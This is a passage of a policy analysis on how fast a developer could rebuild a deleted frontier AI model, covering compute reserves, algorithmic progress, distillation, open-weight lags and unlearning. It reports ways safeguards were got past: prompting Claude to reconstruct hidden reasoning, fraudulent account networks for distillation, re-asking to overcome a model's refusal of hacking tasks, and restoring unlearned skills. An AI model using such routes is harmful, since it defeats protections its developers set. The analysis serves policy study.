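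Plan A proposes destroying most of the chips if the agreement breaks down. The United States would place nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would place its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's. Each side would keep only an agreed reserve.

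The size of that reserve would determine how quickly each side could rebuild a model. Turning the training formula around gives the largest reserve that still guarantees a minimum length for the final run:

reserve = training compute / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 86,400 × minimum days)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year at 40 percent utilisation, each side could keep at most about 40,000 H100-equivalents. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 8,000. The parties would also have to lower the limit as better methods reduced the compute needed.

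backslashN saw Anthropic's low compute figures as bad news for this plan. Plan A would allow developers to publish improvements in their methods, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under monitoring. If a frontier model takes a fifth of the compute that the planners expected, a hidden cluster can also be a fifth of the size. Growth makes the problem harder. One percent of the chips operating at the end of 2025 would be 160,000, enough to finish the larger run in 90 days. If the world's stock tripled and the hidden share stayed the same, the time would fall to 30.

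The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would only partly avoid this problem, because it would track new chips without stopping their production. But with large training runs banned, companies would have less reason to buy chips, so the total stock would probably grow more slowly.

Destroying the chips would also mean losing about $50 billion of investment per million H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices, and a government might hesitate to order that over a breach that the other side denied. An online critique titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute but lacks decision procedures. This gap is serious because the reserve limits a rebuild only if all other compute has been destroyed. Plan A could leave a longer reconstitution time than a cap on training would if the destruction works, but if it fails, the rebuilder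 has many more chips than it started with and may need only days for the final run.

The two countries would also have to agree on how to divide the reserves. Plan A would base the division on the balance of power before the deal. If that meant the shares of computing power that have gone to the United States (72 percent) and China (10 percent), China would get about 5,600 chips for an American reserve of 40,000. The United States could then repeat the larger run in a year, while China would need seven years with the same methods.

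## How algorithmic progress lowers the cost of rebuilding

If a developer waits two years before rebuilding its model, other researchers will by then have found ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and the developer can use any that have become public. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is low among the published estimates, a run that took 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 16 days on the same hardware. At some of the higher estimates, it would take less than a day.

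### Where the savings come from

Some savings came from correcting mistakes. Developers trained early language models on web pages full of duplicated text, and made the models too large for the data they used. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 how to better divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts this correction and the removal of duplicated text among the field's easiest gains, each of which can be made only once.

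Other savings come from model design. In 2017 developers began replacing LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process a whole passage at once and make much better use of large amounts of compute. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the model processes each word, and this roughly halves the compute needed.

Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent savings could come from better data rather than better model design. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, use other models to write new examples, and choose the mix to suit the tasks they care about.

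Researchers express all these savings as a single number. If a new method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach what an older one reached with 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is threefold. An early measurement used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that matching AlexNet took 97.7 percent less compute by 2019, which works out to a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

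*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target accuracy was easy or hard. Progress looks slow with an easy target because older methods could also have reached it with a little more compute. Analysts therefore can't safely apply a rate measured for one capability to another.

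### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is the rise, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability after somebody has first reached it. Anyone rebuilding a relinquished capability benefits from catch-up progress, because they are aiming at a level they have already reached.

Developers can catch up faster than the frontier advances, partly because they can learn from earlier developers and train on the outputs of their models. The first model to reach a level of capability also often uses more compute than necessary. Grok 4 seems to be an example, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A reduction of that size would cut the 145-day run to 29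 days.

OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods, since it is unlikely that anyone discovered a fivefold saving in that month. A developer whose first run was wasteful can therefore gain a lot by copying its competitors, but one whose first run was efficient has to wait for new ideas.

### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a formula for a model's prediction error *L*, given its number of weights *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

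*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as the model and data grow. To measure progress, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year, so that a later model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more data. They fitted the growth rates to published results and found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year.

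That method assumes every developer is equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly false. It also covers only pretraining, so it excludes the gains from teaching models to reason through long problems. Epoch AI's 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 38 tests into one capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F*:

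*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average *k* was 0.168. At the frontier *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

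The result is very sensitive to *k*. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the improvement must come from better methods. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, within a full range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the proposed agreement to cap training runs, measured catch-up more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined index of ten tests. For each score level, he recorded the least compute anyone had used to reach it so far, then fitted a trend line to those records. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

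| Source | Fall in compute per year | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones |
| Epoch AI (the writer's own guess) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
| Scher (overall judgement) | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Catch-up, including distilled models |

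Scher's trend lines are steep partly because each is based on only a few models. The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Since the method picks the model trained with the least compute at each level, one mistaken compute figure can determine the trend. Critics who discussed the post with him added that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that newer models often save training compute by using more compute each time they run. But they disagreed with Scher more about what the measure means than about its size, and one of them, asked to forecast the same measure a year ahead, still expected a fall of about 13-fold.

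A factor of 3 is probably too low for a rebuilder because it leaves out post-training and much of what makes catching up easier. Scher's rates already include the benefit of training on other models' outputs, so adding a separate saving for distillation would count part of that benefit twice. The sixfold estimate is the most suitable middle figure for methods and data alone. It tries to exclude distilled models, although developers often don't disclose which models those are.

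### Savings that depend on scale

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed by about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that saving, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested, together with the switch from LSTMs, saved less than tenfold.

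Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the trend for notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold reduction in compute, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that reduction came from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data.

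This matters because a rebuilder's baseline is its own deleted model. That model was almost certainly a transformer with a sensible balance of data, so the rebuilder can't make those savings again. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM but be zero when measured against a recent transformer.

The transformer can't explain Scher's results, however, because developers had adopted it years before his data begin. Epoch AI also notes that the experiments were tiny and required extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. It adds that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which it thinks better data explains more easily. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their work is better evidence about model design than about progress as a whole.

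### The same run two years later

If the compute needed for a training run falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after two years the run takes 1/*g*² of the original time on the same chips.

| Annual fall in compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 3 times | 16 days | 3 days | 161 days |
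| 6 times | 4 days | 19 hours | 40 days |
| 16 times | 14 hours | 3 hours | 6 days |

The bottom row deserves little trust because an improvement of 60 times a year would implausibly cut the 145-day run to about an hour. The early savings probably come from replacing a wasteful first run, which a developer can do only once.

For a rebuilder with many chips, the choice between these rates matters less than it seems. If preparation and testing take two months, a rebuild on 100,000 chips takes about 205 days with no algorithmic progress. Progress at the threefold rate cuts this to 76 days, and the sixfold rate cuts it only slightly further, to 64.

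The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more to a rebuilder with few chips. With 10,000 chips, rebuilding takes 221 days at a threefold rate and 100 days at a sixfold rate, including the same two months of preparation. A site also becomes hard to find at about this size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation fell, inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lost the ability to monitor known chips or track new ones.

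### Cheaper chips and better methods

Cheaper hardware and better methods both help a rebuilder who has to rent or buy chips, and prices reflect both. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects for the cost of running models. It found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

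They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. On a test of graduate-level science, prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and only 1.7-fold at the lowest. The cost of running the best available models rose over the same period because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

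Falling prices also affect the test for whether a developer has regained the capability. A fixed spending limit buys more work from a model each year, so a system too weak to pass within the limit in 2026 might pass in 2028. The parties could avoid this by setting the limit in computing operations, although better methods would still allow more work within the same number of operations.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how much training compute a developer can save when it replaces its own model. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests, and Scher calculates that Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, and a comparison of training compute alone would leave out that cost.

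### Restricting research

A cap on training runs becomes weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs after 4.2 years. It would take 2.6 years at a sixfold annual decline and 1.7 years at a sixteenfold one.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research as well as training. Their agreement would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for evading monitoring. Governments would write the prohibitions into law and look for violations through several methods, including interviews and whistleblowers.

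How much this would slow progress depends on how much research stops and how much of it was duplication. Tadepalli uses a standard economic model in which technology *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *δ* *R*^λ / *A*^β

*R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, because losing some of them then slows progress less.

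Suppose the agreement stops 90 percent of research at a time when the compute needed would otherwise fall threefold a year. If *λ* is 1, the growth rate also drops by 90 percent, and after two years the 145-day run still takes 116 days. If *λ* is 0.5, nearly a third of the growth rate remains and the run takes 72 days, which is still much longer than the 16 days it would take without the agreement. These values are only examples, and the calculation ignores the effect of *β*.

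The training cap might slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale, researchers without large amounts of compute will struggle to recognise them. Developers have also found that many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so a researcher limited to legal experiments could have the right idea and be unable to tell.

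The main practical objection is that small experiments are almost impossible to detect. The agreement would leave runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, and 16 H100s could finish a run just under that limit in about 18 days at 40 percent utilisation. Gundlach and colleagues learned a good deal from experiments of no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, each of which a single H100 could complete in under an hour. Inspectors would not notice such work by monitoring chips, so they would have to monitor people. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both.

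A ban would also need to cover data. If better data produces most of the savings, a company could make progress by collecting and filtering text or writing new practice tasks, and it could present much of this as ordinary product work. A broad ban would interfere with permitted uses of AI, while a narrow one would still allow this work. Monitoring researchers closely enough to distinguish it from ordinary product work would be intrusive, and Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers as a way to stop methods from leaking.

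### How much would leak under Plan A

Plan A would allow some research to continue even though secret projects would learn from it. One member of the Plan A team has estimated how much those projects would learn under three levels of openness.

With total research transparency, developers would publish all their training code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secret. With filtered transparency, selected researchers and auditors would work in long-term isolation and send out only agreed information about safety. Algorithmic security, the strictest option, would also isolate them but allow almost no outside communication.

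The estimates assume that half of progress in capability comes from methods and data and half from training compute, and that a secret project could get the benefit of that compute by stealing weights. Under total transparency, 67 percent of the progress in methods and data leaks, along with 10 percent of the weights, which averages to about 38 percent. The published table labels the 67 percent as the share defended, but the totals add up only if it is the share that leaks.

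The last two columns below apply the leaked share of methods and data to the 145-day run. They assume that research continues at its old pace for two years and that a project receiving 67 percent of the progress gets 67 percent of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

| Level of openness | All progress leaked | Methods and data leaked | Run after two years at 3 times a year | Run after two years at 16 times a year |
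|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 67% | 33 days | 4 days |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 47% | 52 days | 11 days |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 14% | 107 days | 67 days |

By these figures, strict secrecy would more than triple the length of a secret project's training run. But it would also leave the public and most governments with almost none of the information they need to judge whether permitted AI systems are safe. The same team member estimates that outsiders would have 90 percent of this information under total transparency, 40 percent under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. Plan A's team accepts more leakage partly because it expects safety rules to slow research, and because companies have less reason to invent methods that competitors can copy immediately.

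The leakage estimates are guesses by people who favour the plan, and they apply only to secret projects that learn from outside. They are of little use for judging how quickly a government could rebuild if it openly left the agreement after its own researchers had taken part in the permitted work. Even under algorithmic security, that government could end its researchers' isolation and have them use everything they had learned to rebuild.

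## What surviving models give a rebuilder

A rebuilder can use surviving models as well as methods. When one developer deletes its best model, every other developer's models remain, and anyone can download some of them. The answers the deleted model gave while it was running also remain. Through distillation, a rebuilder can train a new model on those answers and on the surviving models' outputs. In some cases, it can skip the training and download a model that already passes the test.

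### How distillation works

In the simplest version of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student predicts each token of an answer from the tokens before it, as in pretraining.

The original method gives the student more to learn from. At each step the teacher assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* it might write next, and the student assigns its own probability *q*(*v*). The training software then adjusts the student to reduce

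−Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*)

summed over all possible tokens. With answers alone, it can only reduce −ln *q*(*w*) for the one token *w* that the teacher wrote. The full probabilities show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from each example. A developer can get them from any model whose weights it holds, but companies that sell access usually reveal few or none.

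For hard problems, a model's reasoning is more useful than its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a student model trained on these traces can learn to check a result or try a second approach. Companies often hide the traces for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek got reasoning traces anyway by asking Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

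Distillation saves a rebuilder much of the work of preparing post-training data, and some of the experiments to find out which data works. It can also replace part of the reinforcement learning, because the student model starts from good solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. But the student has to be competent already, so the rebuilder still needs a pretrained base model, either its own or someone else's.

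### What experiments have measured

In the best-known public case, from January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

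| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights scores within five points of its teacher, R1, on MATH but 22 points behind it on GPQA. An inspector who tested a small distilled model only on easier mathematics such as MATH could conclude that it had regained R1's ability when it had regained only a narrow part of it.

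The training itself took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total around 4 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb, training the largest student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in a day and a half. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave both the chips and the run unmonitored.

Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, matching the students' GPQA scores would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken orders of magnitude more. The evidence for general ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, and human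 judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers would still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

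People can easily overrate a student model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The base models were weak by current standards and the examples contained no long reasoning traces, so the result is weaker evidence of what distillation can do today. It is still a good reason to test a suspected rebuild on unfamiliar problems.

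In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured how the benefit of distillation changes with scale. They trained many pairs of teacher and student models and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of training data and the quality of the teacher. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of compute that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that point, ordinary pretraining does equally well. If the teacher is too strong, the student learns less from it than from a weaker one.

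These results come from pretraining with the teacher's full probabilities, so they apply only loosely to reasoning traces. But they suggest that distillation helps a rebuilder with little compute more than one with a lot. A former holder with 100,000 chips would probably save a smaller share of its work than a hidden project with 10,000.

### Open-weight models

Deleting a model may achieve little once others have caught up. Grok 4 has the largest known training run, and Epoch AI scores it at 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Less than seven months after Grok 4's release, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 86 times less than Grok 4. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, and Grok 4's training was unusually wasteful.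 Even so, if xAI had deleted Grok 4 on the day it came out, it could have downloaded a replacement by January 2026, at least by this measure.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lead averaged 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in tests covering five subjects. Open-weight models are about seven months behind on one of Epoch AI's own tests, which asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and found that the public tests understate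 the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full, Epoch AI's four-month figure would rise to nearly eight months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in the long attack.

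AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The lag it found, four to seven months, is shorter than the six to ten months it found for most of 2025. The lag may grow, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026 that no open model had matched when AISI ran its tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivals the leading American ones on key tests, although those were not specifically hacking tests.

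The lag limits how long a rebuild can take. Suppose open-weight models are *L* months behind, and a developer decides to rebuild *m* months after it first released the model it later deleted. If other developers continue at the same pace, then

reconstitution time ≤ *L* − *m*

and once *m* exceeds *L*, the developer needs only the time to download and test a published model. With a four-month lag, a developer that released its model two months before the decision would wait at most two months. With an eight-month lag it would wait at most six. If it decides two years after the deletion, it can rebuild within days under either figure, even if it has given up its data centres and lost all its researchers, as long as it can find a few chips to run the model on.

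One holder acting alone can therefore delay its own recovery by a few months at most. This limit is less reliable if several leading developers stop together, because the followers depend on them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading laboratory makes an advance and others work out what it did and copy it. If the leaders delete their models and publish nothing new, the followers lose both the advances they copy and the models they learn from, so recovery will probably take longer than the followers' current lag, as in Gan's model.

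### Rivals' models reached through paid access

The best closed models are better teachers than any model a rebuilder can download, and their owners sell access to them. The terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but in 2026 several companies and US officials accused Chinese developers of doing so on a very large scale.

Anthropic said in February that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half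 its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In the same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models by new and disguised methods, Defense One (2026) reports. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and concludes that the practice has significantly shortened their development times.

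None of this establishes how much distillation would shorten a rebuild. China has rejected the accusations, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes them as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, accepted in testimony to Congress that the campaigns were serious. But Chan (2026) said that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to original research that American specialists recognise. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes.

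The American government's statements about distillation differ. Kratsios wrote that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports his view that the copies can appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The results from DeepSeek's student models fit his account better than they fit the claim that distillation is the core of the whole Chinese effort.

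Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the question. Its essay *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls on chip exports, attributes China's closeness to a combination of talent, evasion of export controls and distillation. Anthropic can see the requests that reached its servers, but not what the other companies did with the answers. Its counts suggest that the effect varied greatly between companies. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Epoch AI uses as a rough guide, MiniMax could have collected at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the students in the table. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have given it only 1.5 billion. Measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model with and without the answers, and nobody has published such a comparison for any of these companies.

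A rebuilder could collect the material quickly and cheaply. If 20,000 accounts each made 30 requests a day, they would reach 13 million requests in about three weeks. The cost is harder to estimate because companies charge much more for new text than for text the model rereads. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus, so 100 billion tokens would cost about $85,000 at the same average price. Even at thirty times that price, the bill would be less than 2 percent of the cost of the cheapest retraining run estimated earlier. The rebuilder would also gain a capable assistant for its engineers.

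However, paid access only helps as far as rivals have good enough models and are willing to sell access to them. If the deleted model was the best in the world, no rival sells an equally good teacher, and the rebuilder has to recover the remaining capability with its own reinforcement learning. Rivals could also reserve their strongest models for customers they trust.

### Outputs stored before deletion

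A developer that has kept the deleted model's answers can train a new model on examples of exactly the standard it needs to reach. Developers routinely accumulate these answers in customer conversations, test results, solutions from reinforcement learning, and text written to train other models.

A developer that expected to lose its model could also prepare an archive of the model's output. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per active weight for each token. A model with 100 billion active weights would therefore need about 2 × 10²² FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, and 1,000 H100s could do this in a little over two days at 10 percent utilisation. The text would take up roughly 400 gigabytes, less than half the space of a top open model's weights. Since the developer would still have the weights, it could also save the model's token probabilities, although those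 files would be larger. An agreement that sets a deletion date several months ahead gives a reluctant developer ample time to do this.

The archive would be most useful in the slowest stage of retraining. In the earlier example of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, inefficient reinforcement learning took 116 of the 231 days. If stored solutions replaced half of that reinforcement learning, which is only an assumption, the rebuild would be 58 days shorter. An archive is less useful than a working teacher because the rebuilder cannot use it to answer new questions or grade the student's attempts. It therefore helps least with mistakes that the student makes but the old model did not.

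Deleting the developer's archive would not remove every copy of a model's conversations. Customers keep their own records, and foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax could still have the answers it got from Claude models even if Anthropic deleted those models.

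### Removing one skill and keeping the weights

Governments worried about a single ability might let a developer keep its model and remove only that ability. Many models are already trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the ability in place. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo the training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

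Unlearning methods go further and adjust the weights until the model can no longer answer questions on the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. After removing a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on those others, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Other researchers have restored much of a removed skill with a handful of examples on unrelated subjects.

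Leaving the material out of the training data works much better than removing it from a trained model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on other subjects. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models treated with existing removal methods could withstand.

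Restoring a skill that someone removed after training took less than about 0.005 percent of the original training, while restoring one that the model had never learned took more than 0.05 percent. For a 145-day run, those shares would be about ten minutes and two hours. This extrapolation from small models is unreliable, and collecting the missing material could take much longer than training on it. Still, both figures are so small that neither method would much delay a developer who had the weights, the data and the intention to rebuild. Filtering the training data does more against outsiders who lack the data or the expertise, though O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone included it in the question.

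Filtering also comes too late for a model that already exists. The developer would have to delete the weights and pretrain a new model, which costs as much as a rebuild. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested an alternative. They suppressed a skill in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy of that model on its outputs. The copy learned the model's remaining skills but not the suppressed one. It resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. These experiments were also small.

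Removal is most plausible for specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a particular pathogen. A model that can find and repair flaws in software already has most of what it needs to exploit them, so removing its ability to exploit flaws would probably damage its ability to find and repair them.

### What limits would add and what users would lose

Restrictions on surviving models would help most against rebuilders with few chips. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold". A training run that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 96 days on 10,000 chips instead of 289, so an agreement that prevented distillation completely would add more than six months. On 100,000 chips it would add only 19 days.

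An agreement has to limit the publication of models before it limits distillation, since a rebuilder that can download an equivalent model has no need to distill one. But anything GLM-5.2 can do will remain available to anyone with the chips to run it, so an agreement can lengthen reconstitution time only for capabilities above those of the best open model when it takes effect. China would also need to take part, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Anthropic says these companies have begun to keep their best models private, which might make a limit easier to negotiate.

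Users would lose a good deal under a ban on new open models. AISI points out that they can run open models on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear. It also notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper. The long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 per run with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Existing users would keep their current models but fall further behind customers who can afford closed ones.

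Limits on paid access are already under way in the United States. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a bill that would publish a list of companies responsible for distillation attacks and authorise sanctions against them. It also describes a White House commitment to share information with developers. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent customers most often posed as them. Honest applicants now face more delay and may have to prove who they are. Companies that hide reasoning traces also make it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer. None of these measures would stop a developer from distilling its own closed model, so an agreement would have to cover the developer's weaker models as well.

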